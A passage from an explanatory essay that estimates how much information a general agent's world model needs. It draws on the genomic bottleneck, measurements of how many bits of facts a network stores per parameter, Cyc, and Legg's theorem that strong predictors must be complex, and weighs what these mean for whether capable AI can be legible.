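in nats, a unit equal to about 1.44 bits. For language, β is 0.285 and $D_0$ is 1.49 billion tokens. With 20 trillion tokens the answer is about 770 billion bits, or 96 gigabytes. That is about a twentieth of the two-terabyte file, or as much as 32,000 of the textbooks from the first section. The estimate extends the scaling law to a very large model, and estimates from loss curves usually come out several times larger than those from requential coding, so the true figure could be well below 96 gigabytes.

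### The genome and the brain

Humans are general agents that grow from a fairly short description. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds, which takes two bits to record, so the whole genome fits in roughly 775 megabytes. An adult brain has about $10^{14}$ synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Identifying one of the brain's 86 billion nerve cells takes about 37 bits, so a plain list of which cell each synapse leads to would fill about 460 terabytes, roughly 600,000 times as much as the genome. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) puts the gap at six orders of magnitude or more.

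The neuroscientist Anthony Zador calls this the genomic bottleneck. Since the genome can't list the connections one by one, it has to contain rules for growing them, and learning has to supply much of the rest. *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024) summarises Zador as arguing that evolution has compressed useful assumptions about the world into the genome, so animals are born with them and don't have to learn everything from scratch.

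Researchers have built artificial versions in which a small "genomic" network generates the connection strengths of a larger one, much as chemical markers on nerve cells guide which ones connect. In other versions, the small network supplies only probabilities, and the program uses them to draw the strengths at random. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) compared networks grown this way with networks trained directly. The grown networks did as well on both tasks and were far more compressible. However, one task was parity, which means determining whether a row of bits contains an odd number of ones. A one-line rule solves parity, so it is not very surprising that a small generator is enough. A task that depends on thousands of unrelated facts would be a harder test.

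*Evolving Decomposed Plasticity Rules for Information-Bottlenecked Meta-Learning* (2021) applies the bottleneck to the rules by which connections change with experience, and lets the network learn the connections themselves. This is closer to how a human child inherits the ability to learn the local language but none of its words.

The genome is good evidence that a learner capable of becoming a general agent can have a short description. Its 775 megabytes also cover the liver, the immune system and the rest of the body, so the part that concerns learning must be smaller. However, the figure leaves out the living cell needed to read the genome.

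The short genome is much weaker evidence about the adult world model. That model can be bounded in the same way as a trained model, with the genome in place of the learning code, a lifetime's experience in place of the data, and chance events during growth in place of the seed. A short genome limits only the first of these terms. Newborn babies have the whole genome but can't do adult tasks such as running a shop. The number of synapses doesn't show that an adult knows a great deal either, because many of the connections may follow from simple growth rules or from chance. Establishing how much people remember takes separate evidence.

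### Relearning instead of remembering

An agent's permanent storage could be tiny if it kept only the short learning algorithm, worked out what it needed when a question came up, and then discarded the result.

Time is the main obstacle. By the usual estimate, training a network takes about six calculations per parameter per token, and running it takes two. Training the trillion-parameter network would therefore take about $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ calculations, the same number as generating 60 trillion tokens with it. A machine that runs the trained network at 100 tokens per second would need about 19,000 years to repeat the training.

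More computing power can sometimes make a short model usable. In another experiment with Rule 54, Finzi and colleagues compared networks that predicted the state after 64 steps directly with networks that first worked out intermediate states. With little computing power, the direct networks did better, and they learned more about the moving patterns as computing power increased. Beyond a certain point, the step-by-step networks suddenly did better and the amount of structure learned dropped sharply, probably because these networks had found the simple rule and had enough computing power to apply it repeatedly. Finzi and colleagues regard this as an unusual case. They accept that simulating the basic laws of physics might in principle replace a large model of natural data, but think that probably no physical observer could carry out the computation.

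An agent could relearn far less at a time. For example, it might spend a few minutes reading the manual before repairing a boiler. Language models already learn from documents in their prompts, but Wyeth points out that the learner at that stage is the highly complicated trained model, not the simple algorithm that produced it. Legg's theorem also limits what any one short learner can learn to predict. Quick relearning may therefore depend on the agent already having a large store of general knowledge.

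If the manual is in a library or on the internet, the agent has moved part of its stored knowledge into external memory, and its own parameters can shrink only as long as it can reach that memory in time. The agent could never relearn some facts by observing the world, such as what a customer ordered last week, unless someone had written them down.

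## The argument from the number of facts in the world

In his August 2025 post about Yudkowsky's tweet, Steven Byrnes asked how an AGI would come to know that tires are usually black. If programmers typed such facts into the source code, the code would grow so long that nobody could follow it. There are many kinds of tires, some of them aren't black, and the black ones stop looking black when they get muddy. If a learning algorithm picks the facts up instead, they take up room in the trained model. Set out in steps, the argument is:

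1. Acting competently in the real world takes a very large number of particular facts.
2. An agent can't derive most of these facts from the others.
3. Each fact that it can't derive takes some bits to store.
4. So the agent's world model is large.

The conclusion follows, but it doesn't specify how large the world model must be. Byrnes thinks 175,000 parameters are far too few to hold what an adult knows, and experiments on how much neural networks and people can remember allow a rough check of that view.

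### What a fact costs

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured the cost of a fact by inventing millions of people. For each person, a program picked a pronoun, a birth date, a birth city, a university, a field of study and an employer at random, and wrote a short biography in English. It had 67,200 dates, 200 cities, 300 universities, 100 fields and 263 employers to choose from, so recording one person's details takes

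$$\log_2(2 \times 67{,}200 \times 200 \times 300 \times 100 \times 263) \approx 47.6 \text{ bits}$$

Since the choices are random, no method of compression can do better than this on average.

They trained networks of between one million and 500 million parameters on the biographies, and calculated how much information each network had stored from how well it predicted the words that carried the facts. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best networks stored about 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. When each fact appeared 100 times, the best networks stored about 1 bit per parameter. The depth and width of the network made little difference. Rounding each parameter to eight bits after training had almost no effect on capacity, but rounding to four bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter. With a little further training, the networks could also answer questions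 about the people, so they had learned more than the wording of the biographies.

At 2 bits per parameter, a network with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li believe that this is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined, though they estimated the number of words in those sources, not the number of facts.

In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained networks on random strings instead of language. Each string had 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a set of 2,048, so a token carried 11 bits, a string carried 704, and no string helped to predict another. As they added strings, the amount a network memorized rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. On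 real text, networks memorized particular passages until they reached capacity. With more data than that, they memorized less about each passage and relied more on patterns that many passages share.

Later measurements of capacity vary with the network and the task. *Linger and Lose* (2026) used the method of Morris and colleagues and found 3.0 to 3.3 bits per parameter in networks of 10 and 25 million parameters, and 2.5 to 2.7 in larger ones. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) found 2.00 in a small set of extra parameters added to a finished language model, and notes that the true capacity may be higher. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) found only 0.785 in small networks that had to memorize random answers to sums. Better training might raise any of these figures.

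In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (October 2026), Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues searched for the smallest network that could memorize every fact in a random list, where a typical entry has the form "Paris, capital of, France". For 49,920 facts, the network's layers needed only 4,617 parameters, but the network also needed a table with a row of numbers for each of the 16,640 things the facts were about. This table held 99% of the network's parameters. With the table included, the networks stored between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter on the six longest lists, close to Allen-Zhu and Li's figure. This fits a proof in *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) that part of a transformer can store F facts with a number of parameters proportional to F log F, since the number of bits in such a list grows at the same rate.

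Suppose a general agent needs 100 million facts, or 5,000 for each of the 20,000 words that Byrnes says an average adult knows. At 50 bits each, slightly more than one invented biography contains, the facts come to 5 billion bits, or 625 megabytes. A network that stores 2 bits per parameter would need 2.5 billion parameters, which is 0.25% of a trillion-parameter network. A fact like the colour of tires probably needs fewer than 50 bits, but the number of facts is a guess, and the total is proportional to it.

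### Facts that follow from other facts

Each of Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies also named the city where the person worked, which was always the city of the employer's headquarters. A network that had learned the locations of 263 headquarters could therefore infer each person's work city from their employer instead of storing it separately, even for ten million people.

Everyday knowledge overlaps in the same way, as in Byrnes's example of muddy tires. Mud hides the colour of whatever it covers, so an agent can use one rule for tires, boots and dogs. With 10,000 kinds of object and 100 conditions such as muddy, wet or burnt, there are a million facts about how things look. An agent could instead store 10,000 normal appearances and 100 rules, and add an entry wherever a rule gives the wrong answer. The more exceptions there are, the less storage this saves. Some knowledge follows no rule.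 Nothing about dogs explains why English speakers call them "dogs", so the agent has to store the word.

Networks can take advantage of such overlap, but only if they are trained well. Basareh and colleagues made some lists in which facts came in pairs, as when two people are each other's siblings, and others in which two facts implied a third, as when the mother of someone's parent is that person's grandmother. With 360 facts or more, these lists fit in smaller networks than random lists of the same length. When the researchers tuned only two of the training settings, as earlier studies had done, the advantage disappeared. A network's size may therefore partly reflect imperfect training, even when the facts would compress well.

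In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026), who works at the company Pine AI, tested facts at the other extreme, using 1,400 questions whose answers a model should be unable to work out. One example is the year in which a little-known institution opened, which takes roughly 9 bits to store if there are about 500 plausible years. Across 93 models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the score. Newer models did not do significantly better than older ones of the same size. Letting models reason at length before answering raised scores by only 2.3 points on average and did not help on the most obscure questions.

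Li contrasts this with reasoning tests, where earlier work found that the number of parameters needed for a given score halves about every three and a half months. The study's estimates of model size are too coarse to measure any one model. They can be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, and they are too low for models that often decline to answer. The overall trend is still good evidence that facts that can't be derived take parameters to store. But Li deliberately chose questions about such facts, so the study doesn't show how much of an agent's competence depends on them. A shopkeeper, for example, needs to know the prices in the shop but not the founding dates of obscure museums.

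### How much people know

Humans are general agents, so the amount an adult remembers would show how much storage is enough for general intelligence. Some researchers estimate this amount from the brain's physical structure. *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain* multiplies $10^{11}$ nerve cells by $10^4$ synapses each and allows one bit per synapse after adjusting for redundancy. This gives $10^{15}$ bits, or 125 terabytes. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* objects that the brain is highly redundant and poorly understood, which is another reason not to infer how much a person knows from a synapse count.

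*How Much Do People Remember?* (Landauer, 1986) uses people's performance to estimate how much information they hold in long-term memory. Some of the estimates are based on the rates at which people take in information and forget it, and others on the amount of information needed for tasks done from memory. The results are around $10^9$ bits, or 125 megabytes, which is less than one bit for each waking second of a seventy-year life. Landauer suggested that the brain has far more capacity than it needs for storage, and that the surplus lets people recall facts flexibly.

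Other methods give different figures. Francis Mollica and Steven Piantadosi estimated in 2019 that an adult's knowledge of a language takes about 1.5 megabytes, most of it for word meanings. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that human behaviour, such as typing, carries about 10 bits per second. A person who stored that much every waking second for seventy years would accumulate about 15 billion bits. Memory could hold more than this, because the senses take in information much faster and people could answer many questions that nobody ever asks them.

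*The SP theory of intelligence and the representation and processing of knowledge* (2016) estimates how much a person knows from the size of the Encyclopaedia Britannica, which it puts at about 4,000 megabytes. It assumes that the everyday things a person knows that aren't in the encyclopaedia roughly balance the things in it that the person doesn't know. No measurement supports this assumption.

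| Basis of the estimate | Bits | Size | Parameters at 2 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language only (Mollica and Piantadosi) | 12 million | 1.5 megabytes | 6 million |
| Memory performance (Landauer) | 1 billion | 125 megabytes | 500 million |
| Ten bits per waking second for 70 years | 15 billion | 1.8 gigabytes | 7 billion |
| Size of an encyclopaedia | 32 billion | 4 gigabytes | 16 billion |
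| One bit per synapse | $10^{15}$ | 125 terabytes | 500 trillion |

Landauer's approach is the most relevant to the description length of a world model, because the shortest description can leave out anything that doesn't affect what the person can do. But it probably gives too low a figure, because tests of memory can easily miss skills such as keeping one's balance, and they leave out inherited knowledge, which people don't remember from experience.

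Byrnes was right that 175,000 parameters are too few. At 2 bits each, they hold 350,000 bits, about a thirtieth of the estimate for language alone. But 175 million parameters, the other size he considered, would hold 350 million bits, about a third of Landauer's figure. If Landauer was roughly right, a network small enough to run on a phone could store everything an adult remembers, provided that training stored information in it as efficiently as in the experiments and that other parts of the network handled the reasoning.

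### Small for a computer, long for a reader

The 625 megabytes in the illustration would fit on a phone many times over, but it would take a person years to check the facts they encode. If all 100 million facts were already written out in plain English, one to a line, a reader who checked one every five seconds for eight hours every day would need about 48 years. Even Landauer's billion bits, at 50 bits per fact, would take nine and a half years.

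A thousand readers could get through the longer list in under three weeks, so its length would not stop a government or a large company from checking it. But each reader would see only a thousandth of the facts, and a dangerous conclusion might depend on two facts that went to different readers. A trained network also doesn't come with such a list, so someone would first have to extract the facts from its parameters.

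### Cyc

The best-known attempt to write the list by hand is Cyc, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started in 1984. His team set out to record the common sense that encyclopaedias leave out because their readers already have it. They wrote it in formal logic, starting with simple statements such as "all trees are plants", so that a program could draw conclusions from it. Lenat hoped that Cyc would eventually have enough knowledge to learn the rest by reading.

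In an often-told anecdote, Cyc was processing a story about a man named Fred who was shaving with an electric razor. One of its rules was that people have no electrical parts, so it generated a question about whether Fred was still a person while he shaved. The team could fix a mistake like this by adding a statement about people holding tools, but there were always more to find.

According to Yuxi Liu's 2025 obituary of the project, Cyc grew to about 30 million statements over four decades, which took 2,000 person-years of work and cost some $200 million, or about $7 per statement. Lenat's company, Cycorp, found customers for particular applications, but Cyc never became generally intelligent or able to educate itself.

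At 50 bits per statement, Cyc contains 1.5 billion bits, which is more than Landauer's estimate for a person. Yet any adult has far more common sense than Cyc. Cyc may contain the wrong facts, Landauer's estimate may be much too low, or much of what people know may not take the form of statements. One reply to Byrnes's post made a similar point about why rule-based systems lost to neural networks. Images and sounds reach a computer as long rows of numbers, and recognizing something in them means weighing many weak clues at once. A person can recognize a tire in a bad photograph without being able to write down how. If much of what people know is like this, counting facts leaves out part of their knowledge, and the 625 megabytes in the illustration is too low.

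An engineer could read any one of Cyc's statements, so people can keep a large body of knowledge in readable form. They couldn't write a readable body of knowledge that made the program generally capable, but Cyc's failure doesn't settle whether a machine could.

### Which facts an agent needs

An agent doesn't have to store every fact it uses. It can look some of them up, as a small model with a search tool does, if it knows what to search for and has the time. It can also ignore any fact it doesn't need for its goals, and Byrnes himself has made an argument on this point that limits what counting facts can show.

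One objection to Thane Ruthenis's *Research Agenda* is that the world contains endless facts, and a system needs goals to choose which ones to study. Someone who cared about wrinkled shirts could look for mathematical theorems in the patterns of the wrinkles, or test whether a wool shirt wrinkles differently depending on what the sheep ate. The number of possible inventions is larger still. But if goals determine which facts an agent studies, the endless supply of facts can't show that the agent must store an enormous number of them, because no agent needs most of them.

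Ruthenis answered that people could do the selecting, by training the model only on data about the subject they want to understand. He also argued that world models are "lazy", meaning that they store knowledge as parts and put a particular concept together only when someone needs it. For example, anyone who knows about triangles and lightbulbs can come up with a triangular lightbulb without having stored the idea. He expects inventions to work the same way, with a human operator choosing which concepts to combine if the model can't do this without goals of its own.

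The lightbulb example is a good answer to the worry about combinations. A thousand shapes and a thousand household objects make a million pairs, but a model only has to store the two thousand parts. Storing parts saves space only when the parts determine the answer, so the example is a weaker answer to Byrnes's question about the sheep. Someone can form the idea that diet affects wrinkles from its parts, but to learn whether it does, they need an experiment or a detailed enough theory of wool.

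Li found that today's language models tend to learn the facts that appear most often in their training text, whether or not anyone will need them. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed their biographies with junk text, so that seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk, and showed each useful fact 100 times. The networks stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the junk. When every useful passage carried the same special token, much as a web page carries the name of its site, the networks stored half as much as they did without the junk, even though the token's meaning was not specified in training.

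An agent with one narrow job could filter out many more facts than a general agent can, because a general agent doesn't know in advance which goals it will have. It has to keep facts that might be useful, or be able to get them quickly when a new task arrives. How many facts it must keep therefore depends on how varied its tasks are and how long it has to prepare for each one.

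## Legg's theorem: strong predictors must be complex

Estimating the size of a world model by counting facts requires guessing how many facts an agent needs. In 2006 Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proved a theorem that seems to avoid this guess. Roughly, a program that can learn to predict every sequence up to a given complexity must be about that complex itself. Commenters on LessWrong have cited the theorem as a reason to think that capable AI can't be readable.

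### Solomonoff induction

The theorem grew out of Solomonoff induction, a method that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 for predicting the next bit of a sequence. The method considers every program that could be producing the sequence and gives a program of L bits a weight of $2^{-L}$, which is the chance of writing that program by tossing a coin for each bit. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* defines the method in the same way, by feeding coin flips to a universal computer. As each bit arrives, the method drops the programs whose output disagrees with it, then predicts whichever next bit has more total weight among the remaining programs.

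Suppose the sequence so far is 01 repeated a hundred times. A 20-bit program might print 01 forever, while a 35-bit program prints 01 a hundred times and then only ones. Both fit the evidence, but the shorter one has $2^{15}$, or 32,768, times the weight. The method therefore gives a high probability to the next bit being 0. A 1 would rule out the 20-bit program, and the predictions would then follow the 35-bit one.

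If a program of L bits produces the sequence, the method makes at most L mistakes, however long the sequence runs. When the method guesses wrongly, the programs that predicted the right bit held at most half of the remaining weight, so each mistake at least halves the total. The total starts at no more than 1 and never falls below $2^{-L}$, because the program producing the sequence always survives. The total can therefore be halved at most L times.

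Legg, Poland and Zeugmann (2008), in *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models*, give a more general bound that also covers sequences with chance in them. If w is the weight that the learner first gave to the true source, then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta_t^2\right] \le \ln \frac{1}{w}$$

where $\Delta_t^2$ measures how far the learner's probabilities are from the true ones at step t. The total error over all time is at most about the number of bits that a teacher would need to describe the source.

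No computer can carry the method out. Some programs run forever without printing another bit, and no general procedure can tell which ones. A computer can add programs to the total as their output appears, but it can't compute how far the total still is from the true value. Computable methods such as the Lempel-Ziv algorithm can learn some complex sequences but not others. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) asked whether some computable method could be as elegant as Solomonoff's and nearly as general.

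### The sequence that does the opposite

For the theorem, a predictor is a program that takes any finite row of bits and, after a finite time, outputs a guess at the next bit. It learns a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes on it, even if nobody can tell when it has made the last one. K(ω) is the Kolmogorov complexity of an endless sequence ω, and K(p) is the length of the shortest program that makes the same guesses as the predictor p. Legg sets no limit on the predictor's time, memory or data. Even so,

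$$p \text{ learns every } \omega \text{ with } K(\omega) \le n \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; K(p) > n - c$$

where c is a small constant that doesn't depend on n or p. The proof takes four steps:

1. Take any predictor p and write a program q that runs p on the empty row and prints the opposite of its guess. Then q runs p on that one bit, prints the opposite of the new guess, and continues in this way forever.
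2. Since p gets every bit of q's sequence wrong, p doesn't learn it.
3. Apart from a copy of p, q needs only a few lines of code. If these take c bits, the complexity of q's sequence is at most K(p) + c.
4. Now suppose that p learns every sequence of complexity up to n. It doesn't learn q's sequence, so that sequence must have a complexity above n. Hence n < K(p) + c, which is the theorem.

For example, suppose p guesses 0 first and then always guesses that the last bit will repeat. It gets every bit of the simple alternating sequence 101010... wrong. A better predictor might guess two zeros and then always guess the bit from two places back. It gets only the first bit of that sequence wrong, but it gets every bit of 11001100... wrong. Each improved predictor still has a sequence that it always gets wrong, and the program that generates this sequence is at most a few lines longer than the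 predictor.

The proof requires p to finish every guess, because q must have p's guess before it can output the opposite. The proof doesn't apply to Solomonoff induction, because no program can compute its predictions and so none can output their opposites.

The same argument applies to predictors that give probabilities, as language models do. The program q can estimate p's probabilities and print the less likely bit each time, so p does no better than a coin toss. Philip Dawid had already pointed out in 1985 that every statistical forecasting system has sequences on which its probabilities are badly wrong.

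Legg notes that the theorem also holds for measures of complexity that count running time. Flipping a bit takes almost no time, so q needs hardly more time per bit than p does. A predictor that is both short and fast will therefore fail on some sequence that a short program can produce almost as fast.

### How close a predictor can get, and what nobody can prove about it

A predictor needs at least about n bits to learn every sequence of complexity up to n, and Legg shows that it needs hardly more. Let h be the number of programs of at most n bits that go on printing forever. To guess the next bit after k bits, the predictor runs all the programs of at most n bits in parallel until h of them have printed k + 1 bits. It then copies the next bit from the first of these, in a fixed order, whose first k bits match the sequence. The predictor needs h to determine when to stop running the programs.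 There are only finitely many programs, so after enough bits all the wrong ones have been ruled out.

Storing h takes about $n + 1 + 2\log_2(n+1)$ bits, which is 1,021 bits for n = 1,000. The rest of the code has a fixed length. But no procedure can compute h for every n, so Legg has shown that the predictor exists but not how to write it.

Legg also shows that, for any fixed set of axioms that never proves a falsehood, there is a threshold m above which strong predictors can't be verified. For any n above m, the axioms can't prove of any particular predictor that it learns every sequence of complexity up to n. If they could, a program could work through all possible proofs in order until it found one, then print the predictor that the proof was about. This program would contain the axioms, some fixed code and the number n, which takes only about $\log_2 n$ bits to write. The predictor would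 therefore have a complexity of roughly $\log_2 n$, but the theorem requires about n, which is a contradiction for large n. Gregory Chaitin used a similar argument to prove that a fixed set of axioms can't show that any particular string has complexity above some limit.

Legg puts m at around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of axioms and programming language, and concludes that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. The result is narrower than this conclusion suggests, because it only rules out proofs that a predictor learns every sequence up to a given complexity. An engineer could still prove that a predictor always answers within a second, or that it learns every repeating sequence.

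### Putnam and Blum

The trick of constructing a sequence that does the opposite of what a predictor expects is older than Legg's paper. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap wanted a logic of induction that would give a formula for how strongly any evidence confirms any hypothesis. In 1963 Hilary Putnam described this as a plan for a universal learning machine, and argued that no such machine is possible because for any computable rule there is a computable pattern that defeats it. *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (Sterkenburg, 2018) examines whether Solomonoff's method, which Leonid Levin later developed, avoids this objection. The method avoids Putnam's construction in one respect, but Sterkenburg argues that the same kind of argument defeats it in another. Legg added a relation between the length of a predictor and the complexity of the sequences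 it can learn.

In *Glass box learners want to be black box*, Cole Wyeth also appeals to Manuel Blum's proof that some problems have no best program, because every program that solves them can be replaced by a much faster one. A commenter explained that the faster program replaces a long computation with a stored table of answers, some of which no procedure could have worked out. The faster program is therefore longer, and Wyeth takes this as another sign that algorithms grow complicated as they approach the best possible performance. But Blum constructed his problems for the proof, so they are weak evidence about the predictions an agent makes in a kitchen or an office.

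### A million random bits, repeated forever

The word "every" in the theorem matters a great deal. A sequence made by tossing a coin a million times and repeating the results forever almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, or 125 kilobytes, because anyone with a program that prints the sequence could recover the results by stopping it after a million bits.

A program of a few hundred bytes can nevertheless learn it. To guess each bit, the program finds the longest run of most recent bits that has occurred before and copies the bit that followed it. During the first pass it makes about 500,000 mistakes, which is the best any predictor can average on a million coin tosses. Forty bits into the second pass, the last forty bits match the stretch exactly a million places back, and the chance that they also match another stretch is about one in a million. From then on the program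 almost certainly makes no mistakes. It would learn a repeating row of a billion bits just as well.

This is consistent with Legg, who uses similar examples. The same program never learns the binary digits of pi, which don't settle into a repeating pattern, although a short program can print them. A short learner can master some sequences that are vastly more complex than it is, but not all of them, or even all the sequences that are only slightly more complex.

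The program has to look back a million places for each guess, so it must keep the last million bits in memory. Legg's K(p) doesn't include those bits, because his predictor receives the whole history afresh for each guess. The program is the learner, and it is still a few hundred bytes long. The stored bits are its model, which has grown to 125 kilobytes. The theorem sets a minimum for K(p), so it limits how simple the learner can be but not the model.

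A complex predictor need not be a good one. For example, a program could output a fixed list of a million coin-toss results as its guesses, whatever its input, and then guess 0 forever. This program would be complex because of the list, but almost useless for prediction.

For a language model, the predictor p could be either the training procedure or the finished network, which goes on learning from its prompts. The training procedure is short, so it will fail to learn some fairly simple sequences however much data it gets. The finished network may be complex enough for the theorem to allow it to be a powerful predictor. But the theorem would require the network to be that complex only if it could learn every sequence up to that level of complexity, and nobody has shown that any network can.

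### Which sequences need a complex predictor

Legg proves that for every n there is a single sequence, of complexity about n, that no predictor shorter than n bits can learn. The proof uses a program that always copies the short predictor with the fewest mistakes so far. The sequence is built so that each term differs from the program's prediction. This makes the current leader wrong at every step, so all the short predictors make infinitely many mistakes.

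These sequences are extremely slow to compute. Suppose some program prints a sequence and, from some point on, reaches the nth bit in fewer than $2^n$ steps. Legg shows that one fixed, short predictor learns every such sequence. After seeing n bits, it runs every program of at most n bits for $2^{n+1}$ steps each, finds the first one in a fixed order whose output matches the sequence so far, and predicts the next bit that program prints. Other limits that grow faster than $2^n$ would work too.

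Ordinary physical processes probably meet this condition easily, so a short learner with unlimited time could learn to predict any of them that follow a computable rule. But it would be too slow to be useful. To predict the next bit after seeing only 100, it would have to run about $2^{101}$ programs for $2^{101}$ steps each, or about $6 \times 10^{60}$ steps. A machine that did $10^{18}$ steps per second would need about $2 \times 10^{35}$ years to make that one prediction.

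A practical version of the theorem would therefore have to limit both the time needed to produce the sequence and the time the predictor can use. Limiting only the first makes the problem trivial, because the short predictor just described can then learn every such sequence. Legg suggested limiting both and also considering how quickly the predictor learns, but warned that this would be much harder to analyse.

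Even without that analysis, pseudorandom generators show that a practical version of the theorem could give only a small lower bound on an agent's complexity. A good generator and its secret seed take under 9,000 bits to write down, but in practice no person or AI system learns to predict the output. General agents therefore don't learn every sequence of complexity up to 9,000 bits. Their n is lower than that, so the bound would be at most about 9,000 bits, or roughly a kilobyte. A general agent may well need gigabytes, but if it does, the reason is the particular things it has to know for its tasks, and the theorem has no bearing on how many of those there are.

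### Opponents that do the opposite

The contrary sequence can seem artificial, because most natural processes don't run a copy of the agent and do the opposite of what it predicts. Whether it rains, for example, doesn't depend on the forecast.

Other agents, however, can act in ways that defeat a predictor. In the game of matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. A player with a copy of the opponent's program can run it before each round and win every time. A spammer with access to a filter can reword a message until it gets through. Traders who discover a pattern in share prices eliminate it by acting on it, so a forecasting rule may stop working once it becomes popular. Legg points out that the theorem extends to agents that act to earn rewards, since they have to predict which actions will earn them.

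Even so, an opponent can play the part of q only if it has the agent's program, or a close imitation of it, and enough time to run it before moving. If two agents each try to run the other before moving, neither finishes, because each is waiting for the other's answer. An agent can also keep its program secret or choose its moves by flipping a coin. In matching pennies, an opponent who can't see the coin wins only half the time. The coin stops the opponent from exploiting the agent's predictions, though it doesn't help the agent predict anything. People also often want others to predict them, which is why drivers signal and shops post their opening hours.

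Opponents like this also don't force an agent to become very large. To beat q, a programmer can add a rule to p that says to guess the opposite if p has been wrong every time so far. The opponent can then copy the new version and contradict it, and the programmer can add another rule. At 100 bytes per rule, a thousand rounds would add 100 kilobytes. Human rivals are harder to deal with because they change tactics for their own reasons, which an agent has to learn about as it learns about anything else.

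### Whether better AI must be less readable

In August 2025, under Steven Byrnes's post about Yudkowsky's tweet, a commenter cited Legg for the claim that a computable learner can predict complex sequences only if it is as complex as they are. The commenter inferred that AI would grow more complicated as it improved, and that its learned parts would become harder to interpret. The commenter also thought the theorem explained much of the failure of MIRI's early research, because methods that are easy to understand tend to be ones that no computer can run.

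The next month, a critic of Thane Ruthenis's plan cited the theorem as a main reason to doubt that one world model could be both powerful enough for the plan and easy to interpret.

Ruthenis hadn't studied the result in depth, but replied that a complex predictor need not be tangled. Nobody can hold all of Wikipedia in their head, but people use it easily because they look up only the article they want.

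The commenter under Byrnes's post left out the word "every". The repetition program is only a few hundred bytes long, yet it predicts a sequence with a million bits of complexity. The commenter also wrongly infers that complex things are unreadable. A telephone directory has high complexity, and anyone can read it. The commenter could still argue that systems often improve by storing more, and that more material takes longer to check. That worry is reasonable, but it depends on how many facts useful prediction requires.

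Ruthenis is right that the theorem does not rule out a well-organised world model. Wikipedia shows that something complex can be well organised, but it is poor evidence that a learned world model will be. People wrote its articles for other people to read and gave each one a title, whereas training that rewards only accurate prediction does not reward making the model readable or labelling its parts.

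Legg's own near-minimal predictor shows how hard a predictor can be to interpret. It consists of a simple loop, which a programmer could understand in a few minutes, and the number h. The whole predictor needs about n bits and the loop is short, so h must account for nearly all of them. This makes h almost incompressible, so its digits look random and no part of it stands for anything in particular.

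A programmer who knew which programs print forever could replace h with a table that records, for each program, whether it does. Every entry would have a plain meaning, but for n = 1,000 the table would have about $2 \times 10^{301}$ entries, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. In this extreme case, the readable version is far too long to use. Wikipedia is at the other extreme, since its articles are already readable at their present length. The theorem is consistent with both, so whether Ruthenis's plan could work depends on how the world is organised.

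## The argument that the world has a short, well-organised description

Legg's theorem leaves open whether a complex world model can be well organised. In his *Research Agenda*, Thane Ruthenis argues that it can, because the world itself is well organised. His case rests on five premises:

1. People understand complicated things in steps small enough for working memory, the handful of items a person can keep in mind at once.
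2. This works because the world really does divide into parts that have simple summaries.
3. A hierarchy of such summaries stores each piece of information only once, so it is also the shortest description of the world.
4. A strong enough compression program would therefore find the hierarchy, and if it measured length in a language such as Python, people could read the result.
5. A computer could do all this in a reasonable time.

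If every premise holds, the same model would be short, well organised and legible, but each premise needs its own test.

### Chunking

People cope with complexity by chunking, or treating a group of things as one thing. A biologist thinks of a body as organs, an organ as tissues and a tissue as cells, and never has to picture all the cells at once. Ruthenis notes that people also reason from the large scale down to the small. To guess how a distant war will affect a friend's job, someone can work out how the war will affect the economy, then the friend's company, then the job, and ignore every other company.

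If every item in a hierarchy has four parts, there are about a trillion items twenty levels down, and a reader who starts at the top can reach any of them in twenty steps. Chunking therefore explains how people could find their way around an enormous model, but it doesn't make the model small, because the trillion items still take up room.

It also works only on material that has some structure. In 1973 the psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon showed people chess positions for five seconds and asked them to put the pieces back. A master did far better than a beginner with positions from real games, but hardly any better when the pieces stood on random squares. Ruthenis argues similarly that people could not have got as far as they have in biology and economics by small steps unless living things and markets divide into parts, so he takes the division to be an objective fact about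 the data.

One weakness of this inference is that the successful sciences may be the ones where small steps happened to work. Biologists spent decades looking for simple rules that predict a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. The first method to predict most shapes accurately was a neural network, AlphaFold, and nobody has yet condensed it into a set of rules.

Ruthenis offers the human mind as a proof of concept. He calls human world models "autosymbolic", meaning that a mind can read its own model as symbols. In a footnote he grants that people may be able to reach some parts of their models only by intuition, and that they can't trace their concepts down to the firing of nerve cells. He thinks an external model as understandable as a person's own would still be legible enough.

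A critic on the forum said the claim is false for most of what experienced people do. Speakers follow rules of grammar that they can't state, and scientists can't fully explain their taste in research problems. The critic added that science looks legible because it is collaborative, and people can build only on the steps that others manage to explain. Ruthenis answered that "cats", "trees" and "grammar" are learned concepts that people can recall and reason with, and that everything people consciously know, including every result of science, has this form.

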